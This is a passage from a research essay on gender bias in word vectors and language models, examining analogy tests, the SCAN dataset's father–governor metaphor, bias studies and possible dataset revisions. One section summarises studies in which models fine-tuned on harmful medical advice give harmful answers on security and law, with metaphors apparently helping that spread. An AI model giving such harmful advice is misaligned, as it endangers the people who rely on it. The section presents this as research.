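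One solution is to compute two directions, one for grammar and one for the gender of people. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) did this for Spanish word vectors. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended the idea to the context-dependent vectors of BERT and similar models. They put nearly 6,000 Spanish and nearly 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things into plain sentences that said little about those things. Their best method subtracts the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine ones.

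Xiao and Li then removed this grammatical direction from the vectors. On average, this shrank the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things by 93 percent, but the gap between job titles such as "actor" and "actriz" by only 18 percent. Grammatical gender and human gender are therefore largely, though not completely, separable in these models.

Grammatical gender may also affect what words mean, but this is less certain. In a well-known psychological study, Spanish speakers, for whom a bridge is masculine, tended to call bridges strong, while German speakers, for whom a bridge is feminine, tended to call them elegant. Several later studies failed to replicate such results. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) asked two small language models from 2023 to describe nouns in ten languages with adjectives. They translated the adjectives into English to remove grammatical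 endings, then trained a program to guess each noun's gender from them. The program was right 62 percent of the time for one model and 65 percent for the other, so the adjectives carried only a little information about gender.

Metaphor is one possible source of that information. Xiao and Li observe that Spanish writers often associate the moon, "la luna", with softness and emotion, and the sun, "el sol", with strength and dominance. They count such conventions as one kind of "semantic contamination" in the vectors. But their contamination score combines metaphors with accidental patterns of topic and wording, so it can't show how much of the gender information in a noun's vector comes from metaphor.

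## What analogy tests can show about bias

The best-known evidence of gender bias in word vectors is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", from the title of a paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. SCAN's items have the same form, so a reader might expect a model's answers to reveal bias in the same way.

Researchers use analogy questions to test both reasoning and bias, however. In a test of reasoning, whoever writes the question knows the answer. If the question is "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to X", the answer is "Japan", and a program that answers "China" is wrong. In a test for bias, the researcher looks for an answer that reflects a stereotype, and it is often unclear what an unbiased answer would be. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that "he is to actor as she is to X" has an obvious answer, "actress".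 But "man is to doctor as woman is to X" has none, unless it is "doctor" again.

Analogy tests can be used to measure a program's accuracy or to look for bias, but a result in one use doesn't settle the other. A program that gets every capital city right may still link women with nursing, and a program may answer "nurse" only because the question has no good answer.

### The standard method, step by step

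The usual way to solve an analogy with word vectors is called 3CosAdd. Given A:B::C:X, the program searches its vocabulary for the word d whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as B − A + C:

$$X=\underset{d\,\notin\,\{A,B,C\}}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;\cos(d,\;B-A+C)$$

"Argmax" picks the word with the highest value, and the condition underneath excludes the three words in the question. If all the vectors have a length of 1, this score gives the same ranking:

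$$\cos(d,B)-\cos(d,A)+\cos(d,C)$$

For government:household::governor:X, the program therefore looks for a word that is similar to "household" and "governor" but not to "government". With invented similarities, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | household | government | governor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| mother | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
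| parent | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| household | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| governor | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The program has to ignore the last two rows, so it answers "father". "Mother" is closer to "household", but "father" is closer to "governor" and wins by 0.02. The program would give the same answer if the margin were 0.2.

This calculation doesn't represent the idea that a governor heads a government. Petersen and colleagues also cite research in which the method, 3CosAdd, became less accurate as the words in an analogy became less similar, which is a serious problem for testing metaphors. Czinczoll and colleagues tested GloVe with 3CosAdd, so GloVe's score of .006 on SCAN's metaphors may reflect the method as much as the vectors.

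### The ban on repeating a word

"Household" has by far the highest score in the table, and real vectors show the same pattern. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed input words as answers and found that the method returned one of them 98 percent of the time. It would typically return "scream" when asked for the word that is to "scream" as "debugging" is to "debug". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes the problem to the differences between paired words, which are not similar enough from one pair to the next. The step from "debug" to "debugging" points only roughly the same way as the step from "scream" to "screaming", so adding it to "scream" gives a result closer to "scream" than to "screaming".

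Nissim and her colleagues tested the Google News vectors with and without the ban. On the Google analogy set, a standard collection of 19,544 questions with known answers, the accuracy of 3CosAdd fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when they lifted it. They also tried the famous questions about gender:

| Question | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| man:doctor::woman:X | gynecologist | doctor |
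| he:doctor::she:X | nurse | doctor |
| man:computer programmer::woman:X | homemaker | computer programmer |

If the code bans answers that repeat a word from the question, it cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors are like. Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call the vectors biased for failing to produce that answer.

The question can also be read in more than one way. The top answer for "woman" was "gynecologist", perhaps because gynecologists treat women. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog", they got "veterinarian", so the answers may partly reflect who the patient is.

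However, the answers without the ban don't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without it, the method nearly always returns an input word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", so it would probably return "doctor" even if the vectors linked women strongly with nursing. Neither version is a good test of bias, because the method can't give the unbiased answer with the ban and rarely gives any other kind without it.

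Analogy tests are still used as evidence of bias. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) has students complete "man is to surgeon as woman is to X" and presents the answer, "nurse", as evidence of stereotypes in the training text. To judge that evidence, students would need to know whether their code could have returned "surgeon".

### Choosing the questions and the answers

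Bolukbasi and colleagues partly avoided the problem of loaded questions with their other method, which starts from "she" and "he" alone and searches for word pairs. Nissim and colleagues showed how much this method's settings matter by applying it to "man is to doctor as woman is to X". With the original limit on the distance between paired words, the answer was "nurse" for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" for 50,000 and "gynecologist" for 100,000. A stricter limit and a small vocabulary gave "doctors". The original study used the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist", number 51,839.

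Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the work on gender to race and religion, using word vectors computed from American users' Reddit posts. They meant to ask which word is to "caucasian" as "criminal" is to "black", but they accidentally swapped the two groups. Their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of their title. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with them.

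Manzini and colleagues corrected the error in two later versions of the paper, each with a new list of analogies. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce these lists without the ban and checked where each reported word ranked. For five of the six analogies in the second version, an input word ranked above the reported one. In the third version, "landowner" ranked third on average as the completion of "asian is to laborer as black is to X". But "servicemen" ranked about 212th for "black is to homeless as caucasian is to X", and "warzone" ranked 7,172nd for "christian is to familial as muslim is to X".

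These positions may be somewhat unfair to the original researchers, who did not say which formula they had used. Nissim and colleagues used 3CosAdd because it came closest to the published results. Manzini and colleagues also computed five sets of vectors and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five. That protects against random variation in training, but not against choosing the most striking examples from a long list. Their main contribution, a debiasing method, doesn't depend on the examples, because they evaluated it with average similarities. The examples still became better known than the method's details. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in the field, showed some of them in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

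### How much depends on the word pair

Even a researcher who reports every answer has to choose which words stand for men and women. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found that "surgeon" leaned male when they used "she" and "he" but female when they used "woman" and "man". Making the word plural could also reverse the result. On another measure, using "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

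Zhang and her colleagues compared ten such pairs on 320 occupations. Agreement between pairs on which way an occupation leaned was only 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A direction computed from all ten pairs, like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used for debiasing, should be more stable, but they tested the pairs one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to word similarity rather than gender bias. The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" therefore changes the vector little, and the method returns a word close to "computer programmer". "Homemaker" is fairly close, with a cosine of 0.50. The same method completes "man is to apple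 as woman is to X" with "apples", which has nothing to do with gender.

That conclusion probably goes too far. The score of a candidate d in this analogy is

$$\cos(d,\text{computer programmer})+\left[\cos(d,\text{woman})-\cos(d,\text{man})\right]$$

The first part ranks words higher if they are similar to "computer programmer", and the part in brackets ranks them higher if they are closer to "woman" than to "man". Other technical occupations are presumably closer to "computer programmer" than "homemaker" is. If so, "homemaker" can only have come first because of the part in brackets. The analogy would then reflect a real gender association, but a weaker one than the sentence implies, because the vectors need not represent homemaking as the female equivalent of programming.

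### What other measures find in the same vectors

The critics agree that the vectors are biased. In the journal version of their paper, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) write that "human biases are present in word embeddings", and Zhang and colleagues say something similar. Some of the evidence comes from measures such as the Word Embedding Association Test, which the ban can't affect because the test doesn't search for a missing word.

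Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" but provide some of the strongest evidence of bias. From the Google News vectors, they took the 5,000 words that leaned most towards "he" or "she", leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They trained a program on 1,000 of these words to predict which way each one leaned, and it classified about 98 percent of the other 4,000 correctly. This is unsurprising because the vectors still contained the difference between "he" and "she" that defined the two groups. But when they used vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction, the program was still right 89 percent of the time. Words with the same stereotype evidently resemble one another in many ways, as "nurse" resembles "receptionist" and "caregiver".

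Similarity measures are also flawed because they partly depend on how common a word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia at random and computed new vectors. Shuffling destroys every real association, yet common words still leaned male with both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words leaned female with GloVe. This is probably because male words are more common than female ones. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their text and "she" 3.5 million times. Since "governor" is a fairly common word, some of its apparent maleness could come from frequency alone.

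### Why a score on a metaphor doesn't measure gender bias

The ban matters less for government:household::governor:X than for the question about doctors, because the expected answer, "father", is not one of the words in the question. The difficulty is that a researcher looking for bias would also count "father" as a bad sign.

A model can fail the item and still be strongly biased toward men. Suppose one model ranks "father" 40th and "mother" 4,000th. Its reciprocal rank is 1/40, or 0.025, which is close to complete failure. Another model that ranks "mother" first and "father" second scores 0.5, twenty times as much.

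Passing is also ambiguous. The model may have ranked "father" first by a tiny margin, as in the invented example, memorized the item from the published dataset, or used only part of the question. Petersen and colleagues describe a study in which language models seemed to solve some analogies by choosing a word associated with the third term, without using the first two. In the SCAN item, a model could take the opposite shortcut and answer "father" because fathers live in households, whatever job the question mentions.

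Linzen checked analogy tests of word vectors by leaving out parts of the question and seeing whether the answer stayed the same. For plurals such as banana:bananas, taking the nearest neighbour of the third word gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, so high scores on plurals are poor evidence of analogical reasoning. The same check would work for SCAN. If a model also answers "father" when "secretary" or "servant" replaces "governor", its answer is not evidence of anything specific to governors.

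### Comparing father, mother and parent

A better test would put "father", "mother" and "parent" in the same place and compare their probabilities without treating any of them as correct. With a language model, a researcher could use the sentence "If a government is like a household, then a governor is like a", and record how probable each of the three words is as the next one. For any role r, the preference for "father" over "mother" is

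$$L(r)=\ln\frac{P(\text{father}\mid r)}{P(\text{mother}\mid r)}$$

To cancel the model's general preference for one word, as Stepanova and colleagues did with "boys" and "girls", the researcher should subtract the result for a control role, a gender-neutral word about as common as "governor", in the same sentence:

$$B=L(\text{governor})-L(\text{control})$$

Here are some invented probabilities:

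| Role in the sentence | father | mother | parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| governor | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| control | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

"Father" is ten times as probable as "mother" for the governor and twice as probable for the control, so B is ln 10 − ln 2, or about 1.61. This means the ratio of "father" to "mother" is five times as high for the governor as for the control. The same calculation with "parent" in place of "mother" gives a factor of about 2.7. The test includes "parent" because a model that ranked it above both other words would have completed the metaphor without specifying the sex of the head of the household.

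Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, used a similar subtraction to measure how a sentence changes a model's preference for female or male pronouns. They found that a stereotypically female thing that was merely present in the scene, such as a flower shop that someone walked past, raised the share of female answers from 14.2 to 34.8 percent. The word "household" could have an effect of its own, so the control sentence must also include it for that effect to cancel. Chen and colleagues also found that supposedly neutral concepts shifted the pronouns slightly towards female, so it would be safer to average over several control roles.

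For word vectors, the comparison becomes much simpler. If the researcher subtracts the 3CosAdd score of "mother" from that of "father", first for the governor and then for the control, "household" and "government" contribute the same amount both times and cancel:

$$B=(\text{governor}-\text{control})\cdot(\text{father}-\text{mother})$$

With word vectors, the metaphor has no effect on the result, so an analogy adds nothing to a direct comparison of similarities. In a language model, the words of a sentence affect one another, so the metaphor could change the result. A researcher could measure its effect by repeating the test without the words "If a government is like a household".

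Two further checks would deal with word frequency in vectors. One is to compute vectors from shuffled text and see how large a gap between "father" and "mother" remains. The other is to use the counts directly, as Valentini and colleagues recommend:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{governor}\mid\text{father})}{P(\text{governor}\mid\text{mother})}$$

One measure compares how often "governor" occurs near "father" and near "mother", after allowing for how common those two words are. A measure of this kind showed no clear dependence on word frequency, but it leaned slightly male overall, so it still needs a control role.

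The row about the family and the state in *scientific and creative analogy* matches the parent to the government and the father to the governor, so it would suit the three-way comparison. A researcher could test whether a model makes the same distinction between the institution and the people who run it. Because results vary so much between word pairs, the test should also include "husband" and "wife", and "man" and "woman". If the model favoured the male word for governors only with "father" and "mother", the likely explanation would be the metaphor of the ruler as a father. A preference for the male word in every pair would suggest a broader link between governors and men.

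## Current language models and the effect of their training text

Comparing the probabilities of "father" and "mother" tests how a model would finish one sentence. People mostly use language models to write longer text, and a model that does well on a short test may still produce stereotypes when it writes a whole story.

### Recognising a stereotype and producing one

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note that a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias. In their view, such tests mainly measure whether a model can recognise a stereotype. To find out what models produce, they had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in 10 languages. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced.

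Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as having a job in administrative support, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. With 79 facts and 36 situations, each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories per language. Three language models then read every story and recorded the character's gender, age, religion, income and other attributes. From these records the researchers calculated how much more often an attribute b appeared with a fact a than it did overall:

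$$\mathrm{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Le Jeune and colleagues kept a pair if its lift was at least 2 and the association was unlikely to be due to chance. This left 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as that between being old and being retired. The researchers did not want to decide for themselves which were harmful, so they asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate them. By the median rating, about 15 percent were harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of these stereotypes, and models ranked higher for ability did no better.

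The link from administrative support to women appeared in all ten languages. This result is stronger than it looks because the threshold, a lift of 2, is high. If half of all characters are women, reaching it requires every administrative worker to be a woman, and if 40 percent are women, it requires 80 percent. The threshold probably also excludes many weaker gender associations, since an occupation held by women in 70 percent of the stories would usually fall short.

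Some of the stereotypes are new. All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries. They probably did not learn this from old books, since the term "non-binary" is recent, so outdated gender roles are only part of what models learn.

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the models inherited them from similar pretraining text and fine-tuning, but the stories can't show how much each contributed. The language of the prompt also made a large difference. Roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages.

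The same models later rated the harm of these associations fairly well, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. They tended to overrate the harm of associations about gender and underrate the harm of those about religion, age and immigration. Their ratings were therefore especially cautious about gender, yet the models had still portrayed administrative workers as women.

Multiple-choice tests can look reassuring for a similar reason. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, three commercial models from 2024 chose between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical versions of Reddit posts. Their average score was 0.217, slightly below the score expected by chance, so they usually picked the two versions about equally often. As the paper acknowledges, results from such restricted tests may not predict what a model does in a longer response.

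### Kitchens and garages

Models can also associate gender with places. Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, asked six models from 2022 to 2024 whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, and repeated each question 30 times. They counted a place as gendered if the answers differed significantly from an even split, which requires about 21 of the 30 answers to be the same. Between 32 and all 62 places met this standard, depending on the model.

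Those counts exaggerate the strength of the associations, because they measure how consistently a model answers, not how large a difference it has learned. If a model has learned that 55 percent of the people in kitchens are women, the correct answer to the question is "women", and the model should give it all 30 times. But Su and colleagues report that the models' associations go well beyond real differences in who uses these places, so accurate knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

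They also compared the probabilities that each model gave to words for men and women, which can reveal a preference even when a model declines to answer. GPT-4, for example, declined about a quarter of the questions. GPT-3.5 associated the kitchen, the children's room and the walk-in closet more with women, and the garage, the game room and the yard more with men. The other models showed a similar pattern, and the average correlation between models was above 0.6.

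Of the six models, only Microsoft's small Phi-3 linked private places as a group with women. In the others, the gender associations of different rooms largely cancelled out. A test that used only the word "household" could therefore miss the roles inside it, such as the father in charge and the housekeeper in SCAN's household.

Su and colleagues traced the associations through several stages of training, from the pretraining text to the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during later training. Some stages weakened the associations, but none removed them. Finding an association at each stage doesn't show what caused it. To test whether the text did, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model changes too.

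### Novels from seven decades

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 popular novels, mostly from bestseller lists, and sorted them by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B separately on each decade's novels, which produced 21 models. Each model completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times. GPT-4 sorted the answers into groups, and people who checked 50 of them found that it had sorted 92 percent correctly.

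In Llama, the 1950s novels led to chief executives who were men in 60 percent of answers and women in 8 percent. With the 2010s novels, the figures were 42 and 22 percent. The remaining answers did not make the person's gender clear. The full results are less tidy:

| Percentage of answers, 1950s → 2010s | Llama 3 | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a man | 60 → 42 | 60 → 42 | 70 → 46 |
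| Chief executive is a woman | 8 → 22 | 20 → 22 | 14 → 30 |
| Person who keeps the house is a woman | 50 → 18 | 34 → 16 | 32 → 28 |
| Nurse is a woman | 74 → 76 | 82 → 74 | 76 → 76 |
| Brilliant mathematician is Black | 28 → 6 | 20 → 34 | 14 → 10 |
| Person who defaced a monument is Muslim | 22 → 48 | 22 → 32 | 38 → 42 |

The share of male chief executives fell in all three models, but the share of women hardly changed in Gemini. Nurses remained mostly women. Other associations became worse by present standards. After training on the newest novels, all three models more often made the vandal a Muslim, and Llama's mathematicians were much less often Black, although Gemini's were more often Black. Madhusudan and colleagues describe their trends as consistent across models, but these figures only partly support that. The samples are also small. Llama's increase from 8 to 22 percent represents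 a change from 4 answers to 11.

Part of the change in Llama may have little to do with leadership. When the researchers also asked about a murderer, the share of women in Llama's answers rose from 2 to 12 percent, while the share of men fell from 88 to 60 percent. Newer novels may have more female characters, since the gap between the numbers of male and female authors narrowed over the period.

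When Madhusudan and colleagues computed word vectors from the 1950s novels, they found that the term "CEO" did not occur in them. The novels can therefore have influenced the model's answers about chief executives only through other sentences, perhaps about bosses and company presidents, or just about men. This makes the results more relevant to metaphor, because text can evidently affect how a model completes a sentence about a role that the text never names.

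Word vectors trained only on old books had already shown that associations change with the age of the text. In this experiment, between 64 and 97 novels per decade were enough to change models that had already learned from a vast amount of other writing. This is good evidence that training text influences gender associations in language models. The experiment can't show which sentences were responsible, because novels from different decades differ in almost every way, including their metaphors.

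### Models trained only on old text

A model pretrained on modern text keeps much of what it learned when it is fine-tuned. Several groups have avoided this by pretraining models on old text alone. If outdated gender roles come from old writing, these models should show them without modern influence, but their developers have mostly tested other things.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They tested its general ability and its knowledge of historical events, including events after 1913 that it shouldn't know about. They compared it on both with Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text from before 1931. They did not measure how either model represents women or any other group.

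Luo and colleagues point out that later social values could have leaked into their model, TypewriterLM, and would be hard to detect. Later facts did leak into an early version, which correctly explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced the answer to a likely source, a journal of the US House of Representatives that a library had dated 1789, the year the series began. Anyone who uses such a model to study old gender roles would first have to check that later writing about women's rights hadn't entered the training text through similar dating errors.

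Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, came closer to measuring prejudice, though not about gender. Kocur trained several small models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines. The largest model then continued 2,577 openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. It named such a group in 320 continuations (12.4 percent). Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If the other 288 are similar, about 1 percent of all continuations contain prejudice, but with only three cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 percent.

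Modern language models were little help with this judgement. Kocur had five of them apply the same written criterion to an earlier set of 301 continuations, and the highest rate of prejudice any model found was more than six times the lowest.

Single samples are more striking but harder to interpret. When Kocur began a text with a phrase from the period about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model continued with a hostile stereotype, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the prompt had already introduced the subject, the sample shows that the model can produce such stereotypes, but not how often it would do so unprompted. Kocur also mentions that Polish print of the time contained much misogynist writing, but does not measure how much of it the models reproduce.

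Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, likewise acknowledges that a model trained on 12,262 Chinese books from before 1840 reproduces the books' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, but reports no measurements of this. Liu's main contribution here is a well-controlled experiment on the effect of adding text. Liu trained two smaller models on the same collection, but gave one of them additional court records and other books from later reigns, which made its training text 2.7 percent longer. Liu then measured how well each model predicted historical annals that neither had seen.

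The two models were within about 2 percent of each other for events in every decade up to the 1810s. From the 1820s, when the added records begin, the model without them did worse, by 7 percent at first and 10 to 20 percent after 1840. The extra text made no difference on a test of people's courtesy names, which court records seldom mention. So a small addition improved the model on closely related material without affecting the rest. If gendered metaphors have a similar effect to Liu's court records, a model that learns "the father of the nation" will get better at similar phrases but write about real governors as before.

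### Metaphors in harmful training data

Experiments with harmful advice suggest that training text can have much wider effects. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject may start to give bad advice about others. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) suspected that metaphors help this behaviour spread, because a metaphor connects two subjects. In their example, people who describe crime as a beast tend to think of hunting and cages, while those who describe it as a virus tend to think of diagnosis and prevention.

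For the main experiment, Hu and colleagues had a language model mark the metaphors in about 19,000 harmful answers to medical questions. The model found 49,772. They then made one version of the data with the metaphors hidden and another with the same number of randomly chosen words or word fragments hidden. The random version served as the control because hiding any words removes information and might weaken the training, so a comparison with the intact data would not have isolated the effect of metaphor.

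They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, on each version and then asked both copies about other subjects. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two levels:

| Questions | Harmful answers, random words masked | Harmful answers, metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Law | 28.0% | 19.3% |
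| TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods | 18.3% | 15.7% |

The researchers also rated 100 samples of the models' reasoning from each condition by hand. They put 66 in the top two levels after random masking and 37 after metaphor masking. The automatic ratings gave a narrower gap for the same samples, so they don't seem to have created the difference.

The choice of masked words is a bigger concern. On a standard test, only 49 percent of the words the detector marked were metaphors, and it missed more than half of the actual metaphors. Hu and colleagues argue that missed metaphors would make the measured effect too small, which is reasonable. But the control masked random words, which include many like "the" and "of", whereas metaphors usually involve verbs or nouns that matter to the sentence. Masking metaphors may have reduced the spread of bad advice partly because it removed more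 of the meaning. A stricter control would mask literal verbs and nouns in the same numbers.

The effect also depended on the model. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), masking metaphors lowered the rate of harmful answers about security only from 37.0 to 35.2 percent. On the legal questions, the rate for a smaller Qwen3 model fell from 13.3 to 10.7 percent, a much smaller drop than in the large one.

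In another experiment, Hu and colleagues added metaphors instead of removing them. They further pretrained Qwen3-32B on 42,700 poems unrelated to medicine, then fine-tuned it on the harmful medical answers. Afterward, 53.8 percent of its answers about security were harmful, compared with 24.5 percent for a model not trained on the poems. This comparison is weak because the second model had no extra pretraining, and 42,700 texts of plain prose might have had a similar effect.

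A follow-up with the smaller DeepSeek model partly dealt with this by including poems with their metaphors masked. After fine-tuning on harmful legal answers, the model gave harmful answers to 7.0 percent of security questions without poems, 12.9 percent with masked poems and 16.4 percent with intact ones. The metaphors can account for at most 3.5 of the 9.4 percentage points that the poems added, and at most 5.3 of 9.4 for medical questions. The rest came from something else about the poems or from the extra training.

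Metaphors also seem to help the effect of good advice carry over to other subjects. Hu and colleagues tried to correct a harmful model with ten examples of sound medical advice. When they masked the metaphors in those examples, 24.5 percent of the model's answers on other subjects were still in the worst category, compared with 16.5 percent when they masked random words instead. With 100 examples, the difference shrank to 1.5 percentage points.

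These results concern harmful advice, not gender bias. They make it more plausible that a metaphor could carry an assumption from one subject to another, such as from households to government. But the metaphors in medical advice are mostly phrases like "fitness is a journey". A model that gives dangerous advice about passwords has also learned something very different from one that assumes governors are men.

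### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trained models on texts that differed only in their gendered metaphors and then measured gender associations in other sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues measured gender bias but varied the whole text, while Hu and colleagues varied metaphors of every kind and measured harm.

Such an experiment could start with four sets of sentences, each used to fine-tune a separate copy of the same model:

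| | With "father" | With "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical | The governor was a father to the state. | The governor was a parent to the state. |
| Literal | The governor met a father at the school. | The governor met a parent at the school. |

The literal sentences control for the effect of "father" merely occurring near "governor". After training, each copy would continue sentences that mention a governor but no family or household. The researcher would calculate the score B for each copy as before, but with "he" and "she" in place of "father" and "mother". The effect of the gendered metaphor is then

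$$M=(B_{\text{metaphor, father}}-B_{\text{metaphor, parent}})-(B_{\text{literal, father}}-B_{\text{literal, parent}})$$

Suppose the metaphorical sentences scored 0.9 with "father" and 0.5 with "parent", and the literal sentences scored 0.6 with "father" and 0.5 with "parent". M would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, changing "parent" to "father" would multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by a factor about 35 percent larger in the metaphorical sentences than in the literal ones.

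The test should also cover roles that the training sentences never mention, such as judges and generals. If M were positive only for governors, the metaphor would have had a narrow effect, like Liu's court records. If M were also positive for the other roles, the father's authority would have spread to leadership in general. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because two copies of a model can differ by chance even after identical training. They would also need a fairly large model, because Hu and colleagues found much weaker effects in models with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. A result of zero from a small model would therefore be only weak evidence that the metaphor has no effect.

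## What mitigation would involve

Nobody has yet run an experiment of that kind, so anyone who maintains SCAN or trains on it has to decide what to do without knowing whether its gendered metaphors affect a model. That is a reason to prefer changes that take little work and are easy to reverse. Changes to the data usually meet both conditions, because a person can read the items, edit them and keep the old version.

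### Five ways to revise the governor–father mapping

| Change | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the pairs with "father" | No model earns credit for them or learns from them | The head of the household, on whom the metaphor depends |
| Label them as dated | Users can filter or study them | Nothing, but training software may ignore the label |
| Replace "father" with "parent" | The male word disappears | Authority over a whole household, and the historical wording |
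| Add versions with "mother" | Women appear in authority | The difference between a common comparison and an invented one |
| Accept several answers | A model can answer "parent" without penalty | Evidence that the model knows the convention |

Deleting only the pair that matches the father with the governor would achieve little, because the household mapping also matches him with the president and the mayor. Deleting all three pairs would leave a servant and a housekeeper but no head of the household. Authority connects the elements of this metaphor, so the remaining pairs would hardly explain why anyone compares a government to a household. Deletion would also remove the examples that Czinczoll and colleagues wanted other researchers to investigate, while similar phrases would remain in the pretraining text.

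A label keeps the whole metaphor, but "assumes that a man heads the household" would be more accurate than "dated." If Lakoff is right about the strict father, American conservatives still think of government in much this way. A label in a separate column helps people who read the file but doesn't affect a program that uses only the four words of each analogy. For the label to reach the model, it has to be part of the sentence, as in "In older political writing, a governor was to a government as a father was to a household." It is unknown whether a model trained on such sentences would treat the father's role as history.

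"Parent" would be a poor replacement for "father" in SCAN's household mapping, where the father is in charge of a servant and a housekeeper and there are no children. "Head of the household" would be closer, but the SCAN experiments compared only the first token of each answer (the first word or piece of a word), so any answer that began with "head" would count as correct. In the row about the family and the state, "parent" already stands for the government. If it also replaced "father" there, the same word would represent the government, the president and the governor.

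There is a better argument for adding "mother", at least in training data. If the data included both father:servant::governor:politician and mother:servant::governor:politician, the objective that Petersen and van der Plas used would pull "governor" minus "politician" towards both "father" minus "servant" and "mother" minus "servant". If "father" and "mother" are mirror images on the gender axis and "servant" is at zero, those two differences have equal and opposite gender components, so the best compromise between them has no gender component.

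Some of the extra analogies would be useless, such as father:mother::governor:governor, because the difference between two identical vectors has no direction. The larger problem is that the extra analogies would make the dataset a less accurate record of language. Three experts matched "father" with "governor", but not "mother", because they considered the match part of a conventional metaphor. Anyone who adds such pairs should mark them as constructed.

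Accepting several answers requires no new items. Czinczoll and colleagues' scoring already credited alternative answers where the data listed them. If "parent" and "mother" were listed, a model that ranked "parent" first would get full credit, but so would a model that answered "mother" only because mothers live in households. Old and new scores would also be slightly harder to compare. SCAN has six pairs with "father", so the change could raise a model's average by at most 6/449, or about 0.013. That is nearly a quarter of GPT-2's overall score of 0.057, though the real effect would be much smaller.

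For a test set, it makes sense to keep the pairs, label them, accept several answers and record which one each model gave. For training, deleting the pairs is easier to defend, because developers have hundreds of other examples for teaching analogical reasoning.

### Finding such items in larger collections

One person can read all of SCAN in an afternoon, but finding the metaphors in a pretraining collection with billions of sentences requires software. The available software finds some kinds of metaphor much better than others.

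Leto, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, look for verbs that writers use metaphorically. Their program picks out pairs of grammatically linked verbs and nouns, such as "burden" and "taxes" in "taxes burden the middle class". A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then classifies the verb as metaphorical or not. On about 10,000 examples from a standard collection, the model found 85 percent of the metaphors, and 78 percent of the pairs it marked as metaphors were correct.

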